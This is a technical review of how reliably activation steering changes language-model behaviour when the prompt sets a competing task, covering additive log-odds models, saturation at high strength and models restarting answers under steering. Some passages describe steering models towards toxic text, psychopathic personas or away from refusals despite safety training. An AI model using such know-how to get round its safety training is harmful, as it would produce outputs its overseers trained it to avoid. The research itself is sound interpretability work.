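# Reliability of activation steering when the prompt sets a competing task

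## How activation steering works and what a competing task is

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters it learned in training. In the most common version, a researcher finds a direction associated with a concept, such as refusal or a famous landmark, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If this works, the text moves towards the concept. The method needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and takes little compute to apply.

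The same steering vector can dominate one answer and leave the next unchanged. Most tests use prompts that already set a task, such as answering a question or writing a story. If the steered behaviour doesn't appear, the task may have interfered, or the vector may be unable to produce the behaviour at all. Telling these explanations apart requires being precise about what is added to which activations.

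### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025) describes how a model processes them in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer turns "cat" into an ID number, such as 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. The model then converts the last vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model used in Braun's experiments and several earlier steering studies, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

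The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Adding a steering vector is a natural thing to try because it enters the stream the same way a layer's output does. The vector then stays there for later layers to read unless one of them deletes it. The paper reports hints that some components do delete information, by reading it and writing back its negative, so an added vector may not survive to the output.

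### Adding a vector

Additive steering replaces the residual stream h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, or dose. Both stay the same whatever the input, so nothing in the push depends on what the prompt asks for.

In a toy model, the activation is h = (2, −1, 0.5), and adding the steering vector v = (0.5, 1, 0) with strength α = 2 gives h′ = (3, 1, 0.5). The rest of the model only adds the second and third numbers to get a score for mentioning a certain bridge. Steering raises that score from −0.5 to 1.5. If the score is a log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a mention to the probability of no mention), the chance of a mention rises from 38% to 82%.

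A second prompt sets a task that makes the bridge a much less likely subject, with h = (2, −4, 0.5). Adding the same vector raises the score from −3.5 to −1.5, and the chance of a mention from 3% to 18%. The vector adds exactly 2 to the score on both prompts, but someone who only checks whether the bridge is mentioned will usually record a success on the first and a failure on the second.

In real models, the layers after the edit are not linear, so the size of the shift can depend on h. Much of the difference between the competing explanations is over how strong this dependence is and whether the prompt's task causes it.

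The best-known demonstration of steering, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, used a slightly different operation. The model was online for 24 hours in May 2024, with an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up until most replies mentioned the bridge, relevant or not. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes this as clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed high value, so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about what a fixed αv would do.

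### Where the vector comes from

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes the difference of means as the most established way to construct a steering vector. The researcher collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that lack it, records the activations at some layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. In one of Braun's datasets, on short-sightedness, a question offers ten dollars now or a hundred after a week. The model processes it twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The vector is the difference between the two activations at the answer token, averaged over 250 such questions.

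In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used numerical optimisation to find vectors to add to a model's activations. In 2023, Activation Addition, by Turner and colleagues, dropped the optimisation and took the difference in activations between two texts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Later that year, Contrastive Activation Addition averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs, and Braun uses that version.

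A vector can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell the two groups of activations apart. A logistic regression probe learns one weight per dimension, and these weights form a direction. This direction may differ from the difference of means, which connects the centres of the groups, because the probe is trained to separate them. A direction that detects a concept well may also not work well for steering the model toward it.

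Sparse autoencoders supply a third kind of vector. These are separate networks that split activations into a very large set of features, or latents, only a few of which are active at once. Each latent has its own direction. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steer by adding a multiple of one latent's direction at every generated token. Software gives the latents labels such as "culinary terms", but these labels are often unreliable, so a disappointing result may just mean that the latent was mislabeled.

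A function vector represents an operation more than a topic. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) build one from prompts containing ten worked examples, such as dog → perro, followed by a new word to translate. They also prepare shuffled prompts that pair the same answers with the wrong words. They find the attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) whose outputs best restore correct translation when inserted into the shuffled prompts, then average those outputs over 45 correct prompts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists other constructions, including style and persona directions.

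### Layer, position and strength

Once researchers have a vector, they still have to choose the layer and token positions at which to add it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 because that leaves half the network to act on the edit, which is a typical reason. That experiment adds the vector at every token position. Contrastive Activation Addition adds it only after the user's prompt, while Shih and colleagues add theirs once, at the prompt's last token. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that repeating the addition lets it influence predictions throughout a response.

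Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because α has no common scale. If v is a raw difference of means, α = 1 adds a vector as long as the distance between the two means. *From Behavior to Mechanism* rescales v to length one, so α is the length of the added vector. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy weather, measures that length as a fraction of the residual stream's average length, and tries eight fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but the text also began to lose coherence there. Steering a calm passage into a storm was easier than the reverse, so the strength needed seems to depend on the existing text.

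Steering can require a strength far greater than the changes that occur naturally in the model. Shih and colleagues compared their function vectors with the natural change at the same spot when correct examples replace shuffled ones. The vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model, and shrinking them to natural size removed nearly all of the effect. A strength that seems large can therefore still be too small. A single fixed strength can also under-steer some inputs and over-steer others, as several studies cited in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found. McKenzie and colleagues respond by tuning the strength separately for each latent until the model's first attempts at an answer average 30 out of 100 for relevance.

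### Measures of reliability

When a test offers two answers, the usual measure is the logit difference,

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ the one that doesn't. Softmax divides both answers by the same total, which cancels, so m equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If those two answers are the only ones that count, m is the log-odds of the behaviour. The steering effect is the change the vector makes on the same prompt:

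Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

An input is anti-steerable if Δm is negative, meaning that the vector moves the model in the wrong direction. The share of anti-steerable inputs is a standard measure of unreliability. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of all inputs in its tests were anti-steerable.

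Free text has no fixed pair of answers to compare, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. The judge in *AxBench* (2025) rates how clearly a concept appears, from 0 to 2, and ignores grammar and logic. McKenzie and colleagues use a judge that rates, from 0 to 100, how well a response answers the question while avoiding the steered topic, so their high scores mean that steering failed. Judged text is closer to what users see, but judging it is a poor way to measure small effects. In the toy example, most single responses would not show the rise from 3% to 18%.

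Steering may also change a model's output because of the vector's length rather than its direction. Any large addition disturbs the model, which may then drop its task or change its answer for reasons unrelated to the concept. The standard check is a norm-matched control, in which the researcher adds a random or unrelated vector of the same length as the steering vector and measures the effect. This control often changes the output too. In the toy model, u = (−1, 0.5, 0) has the same length as v and is perpendicular to it, yet adding 2u still raises the bridge score by 1, half as much as v does.

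*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction, at the study's strength setting of 32, lowered the rate of the target category by 7.8 percentage points. The probe-guided direction still outperformed this control, with a rate 33.9 points above the random direction's when pushed upwards and 24.9 points below it when pushed downwards. However, a single random direction is a weak control. Shih and colleagues scored each vector as a fraction of the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones. In Llama, the function vector scored 0.82 and no other direction of equal length scored above 0.09. In Qwen, comparing the function vector only with a random direction would overstate its specificity. It scored 0.54 against the random direction's 0.18, but three non-random directions, including the function vector for a different task,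 scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose v is a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge. A prompt can stand in four relations to it.

| Relation to the vector | Example | Bridge talk before steering |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | "What should I see in San Francisco?" | Likely |
| Task-free | "Write anything you like." | Unlikely, but nothing stands against it |
| Unrelated task | "How do I bake a sponge cake?" | Very unlikely, since the answer is about cake |
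| Opposing | "How do I bake a sponge cake? Do not mention bridges." | Ruled out by the request |

A competing task is anything the prompt asks for that the steered behaviour does not serve, which covers the last two rows. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, gives an example of the unrelated case under strong steering. He asked Anthropic's model, which was steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge, for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The response had the ingredient list and numbered steps of a normal recipe, but the steering added Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater to the ingredients.

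McKenzie and colleagues treat a latent as unrelated to a prompt if it is not among the 100 most active in the model's normal answers. They sample from the remaining latents, favouring concrete topics over abstract ones. For example, they pair a question about organising closets with the "culinary terms" latent. Braun's multiple-choice questions fit the table less neatly. A question about whether to take ten dollars now or a hundred later sets a task, but the steered behaviour is one of the two permitted answers, so it competes mostly with the model's own preference.

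Task interference is a loss of steering effect that the task causes and that would disappear without the task. Steering can therefore fail on a prompt that contains a task without any interference. In the second toy prompt, the bridge rarely appeared in the text, but Δm was still +2, so by this definition there was no interference.

Suppose the prompt asks for a sponge cake recipe, and the model writes an ordinary one despite being steered with the bridge vector. The effects of the prompt and the vector may simply add up, with the vector applied too weakly to outweigh the recipe request. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a similar account, in which examples in the prompt and steering both shift one underlying belief state. Alternatively, the task may pull the model back on topic, as when McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B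 break off an off-topic answer and return to the question with the vector still active. A third possibility is that the direction itself is the limit. Braun concludes that, for many behaviours, one fixed shift is too simple to match how the model represents them. In that case, removing the recipe request would not help.

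## The view that steering and the prompt add up

If the effects of the prompt and the vector simply add up, the bridge vector has as much effect on the sponge cake prompt as on any other. The model starts further from writing about the bridge, and stronger steering would make up the difference.

It is natural to assume by default that steering and the prompt add up, because both contribute to the same residual stream. This would also explain why a vector can seem to do nothing until the steering strength is large. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that a concept's words can become more likely and still be too rare to appear in sampled text.

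### The belief dynamics model

In November 2025, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a language model's behaviour as a sign of its belief in a concept, where "belief" means a probability. The concept c might be a psychopathic persona, and its complement c′ any other way of answering. If the model's belief in c is 10%, it gives the answer that fits the persona 10% of the time.

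Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change when the prompt x contains evidence. It multiplies the odds of the concept before the evidence by a ratio that measures how much better c predicts the evidence than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds, the belief after reading the prompt. The right side contains the prior log-odds and the evidence from the context.

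In the experiments, the evidence consists of examples in the prompt, each a question followed by the answer the persona would give. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that doesn't fit a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. If all N examples fit the persona, its log-likelihood stays the same and the alternative's falls by N times that amount, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. In practice, language models learn less from each further example, so the formula uses N^(1−δ) instead of N, with δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, four examples provide twice as much evidence as one.

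Steering comes in through the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in their activations. If this holds, a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, w · h plus a constant, gives the log-odds of the concept. Replacing h with h + αv then raises the log-odds by α(w · v). Neither w nor v depends on the prompt, so the shift is the same for every prompt. This gives the full equation:

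log-odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−δ) + aα

- b is the prior log-odds, which show how far the model leans towards the behaviour with no examples and no steering. It is negative for behaviours the model normally avoids.
- N is the number of examples, γ is the evidence from the first one, and δ sets how quickly further examples lose value.
- α is the steering strength, and a is the change in log-odds from one unit of it.

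(The paper itself writes m for the strength and α for the discount.)

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior, since aα doesn't depend on the prompt and can be combined with b. The key assumption is that a is the same for every prompt. If a task interferes with the vector, a should shrink when the task is present. If the direction is poor, a should be close to zero even without a task. If the dose is merely too small, a stays the same, but aα is too small to offset the other two terms.

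### How well the equation fits

The tests used yes/no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Five datasets of 1,000 questions each covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model can't score well by always agreeing. Most of the analysis concerns Llama-3.1-8B, with difference-of-means vectors added at layer 12, where steering worked best. The researchers combined 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 33 steering strengths, from −10 to +10. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts.

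They then fitted a, b, γ and δ to the results for 29 of the 33 strengths, apparently leaving out ±5 and ±10. To test the equation, they hid about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden results. The correlation in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the five datasets, was 0.98. It was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already lean towards, such as an interest in science.

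The equation also predicts where behaviour should flip. The belief passes 50% when the log-odds pass zero, so each strength has its own crossover number of examples:

N* = [−(aα + b) / γ]^(1/(1−δ))

Close to this boundary, small changes have large effects. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability of a behaviour from 1.8% to 4.7% if the log-odds start at −4, but from 38% to 62% if they start at −0.5. A model's behaviour can therefore show little change as examples accumulate, then shift to the persona within a few more. Positive steering reduced the number of examples needed for this shift, and negative steering increased it. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and at 0.91 in Qwen.

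The negative strengths are the most useful data on competing tasks, because there the examples push towards the persona while the vector pushes away from it. The same value of a still fits, which is evidence that a prompt and a vector can add up even when they have opposite effects, at least when the prompt consists of examples and the answer is yes or no.

The correlations are less impressive than they sound. Many combinations lie on long plateaus where the model almost always gives the persona's answer, and any S-shaped curve with its step in roughly the right place will correlate well with such data. Averaging over 100 prompts also hides differences between them. If some prompts were anti-steerable, the mixture of helpful and harmful shifts could still produce a smooth average. So a may be constant for the average prompt but vary a great deal between prompts.

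One exploratory result in the paper also fits poorly with the idea that a single direction works everywhere. The researchers recomputed Llama's psychopathy vector from prompts that already contained examples. Its similarity to the original vector dropped suddenly once the prompt contained an example, and the new vector steered more weakly than the original when both had the same length. The researchers don't have an explanation for this.

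### The dose needed under a weak and a strong prompt

In the persona experiments, every example supports the target behaviour, but the same likelihood assumption also covers examples of the opposite behaviour, which subtract evidence. Suppose that a model shows the target behaviour 12% of the time (b = −2), that each unit of steering strength adds a = 1.5 to the log-odds, and that γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. One contrary example then contributes −1 to the log-odds, and 25 contribute −5.

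| | Weak contrary prompt (1 example) | Strong contrary prompt (25 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without steering | −3 (4.7%) | −7 (0.09%) |
| Log-odds at strength 2 | 0 (50%) | −4 (1.8%) |
| Log-odds at strength 3 | 1.5 (82%) | −2.5 (7.6%) |
| Strength needed to reach 50% | 3 / 1.5 = 2 | 7 / 1.5 ≈ 4.7 |

As in the bridge example, the vector adds the same amount to the log-odds under both prompts, even though the percentages differ. Under the strong prompt, it takes more than twice the steering strength to get the same result.

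The vector may not be usable at that strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering's effect on the log-odds stayed linear up to strengths of about ±3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only about ±1.5 for the other two datasets. If the limit in this example is 3, the vector can add at most 4.5 to the log-odds. Even if the effects of the prompt and vector add up exactly, the behaviour then never exceeds 7.6% under the strong prompt at any usable strength.

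The equation has a term for examples in the prompt but none for an instruction such as "write a recipe". The obvious extension is to replace γN^(1−δ) with the evidence the instruction provides, positive or negative. The persona experiments don't test this extension.

### Steering combined with prompting

If prompts and vectors add up, a prompt that pushes in the same direction as the vector should reduce the steering strength needed. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors targeted topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5. Summarising is a competing task here, since a request for a three-sentence summary doesn't call for cheerful or abusive text. They compared the vector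 with a neutral prompt, an altered prompt without the vector, and the vector and altered prompt together. When they combined the two, the prompt always pushed in the same direction as the vector.

The smallest Llama model's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking the model to emphasize positive outcomes raised the average to 0.27. The steering vector alone raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, so the prompt had the effect of slightly more than one unit of strength. In Gemma 12B, shifting sentiment by 0.5 in either direction took a strength of about ±1.5 with the vector alone and ±0.5 with a matching prompt, so the prompt again replaced about one unit.

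Needing less steering strength matters because high strengths make the text much less fluent. When Braun and colleagues had a language model rate 250 summaries for fluency, the average fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2.

The advantage of combining the two methods shrank at higher strengths. Braun and colleagues call the advantage synergistic, which suggests an effect larger than the sum of the two, but plain addition could produce the same pattern. Sentiment can't rise above 1, so a helpful prompt can add less once the vector has raised sentiment most of the way there. Average sentiment isn't measured in log-odds, so we can't tell from these figures whether the contributions add exactly.

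Toxicity is the most striking case. In Llama 3B, toxic summaries became common at moderate strengths only when the prompt also asked for toxic language. With the vector alone, they became common in Llama 8B only at strengths of 2 or more, where text quality was also deteriorating. Adding the effects of the prompt and the vector can explain this. Suppose that safety training has lowered the log-odds of toxic text to −6, and that the prompt and the vector each add 3. Either one alone raises the probability of toxic text to 4.7%, which few readers would notice, and together they raise it to 50%. But the results would look much the same if the prompt had disabled some active resistance to toxic text. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments in which the prompt opposes the vector.

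### Where addition should break down

The effects of steering and the prompt can't simply add up at very large strengths, because a normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it. As α grows, αv makes up more of the stream, and after rescaling the prompt's share shrinks towards zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if researchers add the vector at every position, the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens under a vector for "evil" included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous", regardless of what the model was supposed to be writing about.

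In the yes/no tests by Bigelow and colleagues, answers at the largest steering strengths drifted to 50%, even after very long runs of examples. Treating 50% as the point where steering overcomes the prompt can therefore mislead. If a behaviour is rare to begin with, a rise to 50% may mean that the vector has overcome the prompt, or that the model is now answering at random.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured what happens between the straight line and the collapse. They used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and went beyond yes/no questions to open-ended prompts about power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. For each prompt they prepared one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, and compared the probabilities that the steered model gave them. The log-odds rose in a straight line at small strengths, then bent, then flattened out. Their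 equation for this is

log-odds = (aα + β)D(α) + b

where β is the contribution of the prompt's own activations, b is a constant, and D(α) is a validity factor. D is close to 1 as long as the activations stay near those the model learned to handle in training, and falls as steering pushes them away. It multiplies β as well as aα, so the prompt's contribution and the vector's fade together. The equation captured more than 95% of the variation in most settings. It has up to nine adjustable numbers, however, against four in the belief dynamics model, and with that many a close fit to a smooth curve isn't surprising.

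Comparing only two prepared answers also misses that a steered model may favour the first over the second and write neither. Xu and colleagues found that the combined probability of the two answers was highest near zero steering strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The log-odds can therefore keep improving while the text turns into gibberish, and this can't be detected from the dose needed to reach 50%.

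Their results also give reason to doubt that steering strength is always the problem. On the psychopathy questions, difference-of-means vectors raised accuracy from 50% to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. The researchers also trained vectors for this purpose, which reached 88% to 99% when added in the same way.

The belief dynamics model is also limited to one concept and its complement. Bigelow and colleagues tested a task with three answers, in which the prompt taught the model scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and the correlation was still 0.96. But the vector contrasted only the normal labelling with the scrambled one, whereas free text offers thousands of alternatives at every token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the total probability of a concept tends to follow an S-shaped curve as steering strength rises, while most of its individual words become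 more likely and then less likely, because a few words take a growing share of the probability. The strength at which each word peaks depends on the prompt. A researcher who counts only the word "bridge" might therefore conclude that steering is weakening when the concept as a whole is becoming more likely. Vectors also affect related concepts. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards sadness changed a model's belief about anger too.

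In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a belief that varies by degree. They gave a small Llama model lists of random numbers and looked at its predictions for the next one. The activations for averages between 300 and 700 lie along a curve. Adding half of the difference between the activations at the two ends moved the predicted average from 300 to about 500. But this straight path left the curve, and the predictions became far more spread out than the numbers in the prompt. The vector therefore changed the model's uncertainty as well as the intended quantity.

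This evidence is compatible with addition at moderate strengths for behaviours that are either present or absent. Two other findings challenge the idea that the vector's shift is independent of the prompt. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B, using multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. The vector helped whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong. The finding comes from only one small model, but if the pattern is general, a task that makes the steered behaviour unlikely could reverse the vector's effect, and stronger steering would then suppress the behaviour further.

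The other finding is that text the model reads after the steered part can undo the steering. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict coin tosses, and used a vector to produce the same prediction that a real record of tosses would. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid the steered prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Across nine models, a real record of 64 tosses had the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones, so sixteen more would weaken its effect without removing it. The steered prediction did persist in a model with a different attention design, and the belief dynamics equation doesn't cover quantities that vary by degree, such as a coin's bias. Still, if a vector simply changed the prior, later evidence should have to outweigh that change. In these two models, a task that supplies relevant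 information after the steered tokens might cancel the vector with far less evidence than it would need if steering and the prompt added up.

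## The view that the task pulls the model back

In the coin-toss experiment, the researchers supplied the new evidence that undid the steering. When a model writes a long answer, its own text also becomes part of its context and may bring it back to its task. For example, the bridge vector might make a sponge cake recipe open with a description of suspension cables. If the model then breaks off, apologises and gives the oven temperature while the vector is still active, the steering and the prompt no longer seem to be two fixed influences that simply add together.

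On this view, the task makes the steered behaviour unlikely at the start, and the model then keeps correcting its output towards what the prompt asked for, which weakens the vector's effect. In the belief dynamics equation, this correction would lower *a*, the vector's effect per unit of strength, perhaps more and more as the answer goes on.

### Restarts in the middle of an answer

The main evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who use the term endogenous steering resistance for a model's recovery from irrelevant steering while it is writing and the vector is still active. They gave five models 38 practical prompts, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92 out of 100. They then steered the models with SAE latents unrelated to the prompt, at strengths meant to lower the average score on the first attempt to 30.

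A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored them separately. It counted a new attempt only if the response contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right". A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) stayed below 1%. Four other judge models rescored a sample of the responses and also found the most recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B.

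In one example, the prompt asked how to calculate probability and the latent concerned positions of the human body. Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, which scored 75. The recovery was incomplete because the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

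None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so they don't normally restart on these prompts. Restarts also don't depend on sparse autoencoders. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from random Wikipedia article titles, it recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses.

### What sets off a restart

A model might restart its answer because an internal mechanism detects the disturbance from steering, or because the text it has just written is plainly off topic. To test these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers into the start of a new answer, then let Llama-3.3-70B continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the copied text, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses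 to the same prompts, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

The steered figure is low partly because this test left out prompts where the model recovered early, since those answers contained too little off-topic text to copy. But even the main experiment's restart rate, 7.4%, is at the bottom of the unsteered range. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the vector seems to make a restart less likely and less successful.

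The additive view can explain this much without any change in the vector's push, if the model's own words count as evidence. The prompt's question is still about probability while the text so far is about lying down, so a correction is a plausible next sentence. Once the model has written a few sentences about probability, they make more of the same likely.

What would be harder to explain is an answer that stays on topic better than its recent text can account for. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries by Llama-3.3-70B. They used a simpler judge to score how relevant the text was in three conditions, all under steering:

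- With no prefix, the average score was 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage written without steering, as long as the text that followed the model's own correction, the continuation averaged 30.4.
- The text that followed the model's own correction averaged 54.5.

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. They suggest that the model's correction may be more useful context than a generic passage, or that the act of correcting activates other internal mechanisms.

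A selection effect could also produce much of this gap. The sample included only the 447 responses whose last attempt scored higher than their first, while the continuations after the on-topic passage were not selected for improvement. In the main experiment, only about half of all restarts improved the answer. If the text after failed restarts scored no higher than the 8.7 baseline, the average after all restarts would be about 32, almost the same as after the on-topic passage. That assumption may be too pessimistic, but a fair test would have to include the failed restarts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model actively resists the vector after correcting itself.

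### Strength, instructions and internal features

Restarts are most common at intermediate steering strengths. The researchers tried ten strengths around the usual level, with about 226 responses at each. Restarts peaked at 2.7% and recoveries at 1.0%, both at strengths slightly below the usual level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. These rates are lower than in the main experiment because the sweep didn't tune the strength to each latent. A recovery rate of 1.0% is only about two responses, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

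The additive view predicts a similar pattern. At intermediate strengths, the steered topic and the task are about equally likely, so a few words can determine which one the model follows. At high strengths, the vector's contribution is too large for a few words about the task to matter.

The researchers also tried to raise and lower the restart rate in Llama-3.3-70B:

| Condition, all with steering | Responses with a restart | Responses that recovered |
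|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 selected latents set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The instruction told the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting. It had the largest effect on the largest model. But first attempts scored about the same as without the instruction, and about half of the restarts still failed. So the instruction made the model try again more often, but it didn't prevent the drift or improve the corrections. It may only have made phrases like "let me start over" more likely. Two of the other wordings named the steered topic and told the model to ignore it, which makes them opposing prompts.

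Fine-tuning had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that went off topic and then corrected themselves, using only the correction as the training target. Adding more of these examples made the model restart more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. A model can evidently learn to announce a correction without getting better at making one. The researchers didn't steer the model during training, and doing so might have taught it more.

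To find features involved in restarts, the researchers compared answers paired with their own prompts to answers paired with different prompts, and identified 26 latents that respond differently in the two cases. Setting these latents to zero cut recoveries by about a quarter, while setting equally active random latents to zero did not. This is good evidence that the 26 latents contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. It is also unclear what they represent. Some were more active in off-topic text and others in on-topic text, and removing either group reduced recoveries. On 20 new prompts, removing all 26 lowered recoveries from 12 in 239 responses to 9 in 238, a difference too small to confirm the effect.

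### Recovery without a restart

Explicit recovery is too rare to explain most steering failures. In the main experiment, steering usually pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic. The model's first attempts averaged 26, and more than 96% of responses contained no successful restart.

But the metric misses answers that drift back to the topic without an explicit correction, and answers that never leave it because later layers cancel the vector. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so an average score of 30 could mean that a third of answers score 90 and the rest score 0. Many of those high-scoring answers might reflect resistance that the metric missed, or the vector might just have been too weak on those prompts.

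McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with a second judge, which rated from 0 to 10 how far a response returned to its topic. They dropped it after a human rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The human gave an average of 3.3 to the responses that the judge had rated 8 or higher. Some of these had never gone off topic, and others were in a foreign language, which the judge had mistaken for a recovery.

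Two papers give reason to expect the network to silently correct some of the steering. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate after researchers remove an earlier part. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found similar compensation after an addition to the activations of diffusion language models, which produce text over a series of denoising steps. The addition altered an internal signal that tracks those steps. When it was made at layer 6, later layers removed most of it, and by the last layers a probe could barely tell the steered activations from normal ones. The most extreme changes lasted longer.

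If ordinary language models treat steering vectors this way, later layers could remove a vector added at low strength before it affects the output. But this correction might not depend on the prompt's task. The layers that remove an unusual activation while the model writes a cake recipe might also remove it when the prompt is "Write anything you like". The model would still be counteracting the vector, but not because of the task, so removing the task wouldn't make steering more reliable. All 38 prompts in the restart experiments set a task, so those results can't show whether the correction depends on having one.

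### Whether resistance grows with capability

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five models and the only one that recovered with any frequency, which suggests that more capable models resist steering more. But the researchers steered it at 41% of its depth, because that layer gave clearer recoveries, and steered three of the other four at about 60%. Steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the edit, so the difference in depth may account for some of the recoveries. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-2-27B rarely recovered when steered at 48%, but the models also differ in architecture and training.

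Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared models within one family. They used Contrastive Activation Addition on chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each multiple-choice question offered a refusal and a harmful answer, and the researchers steered one layer at a time to find the largest effect. The effect shrank with size, and they fitted it with the curve

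y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the fall is therefore between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The shape of the curve isn't evidence of a scaling law, because three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off.

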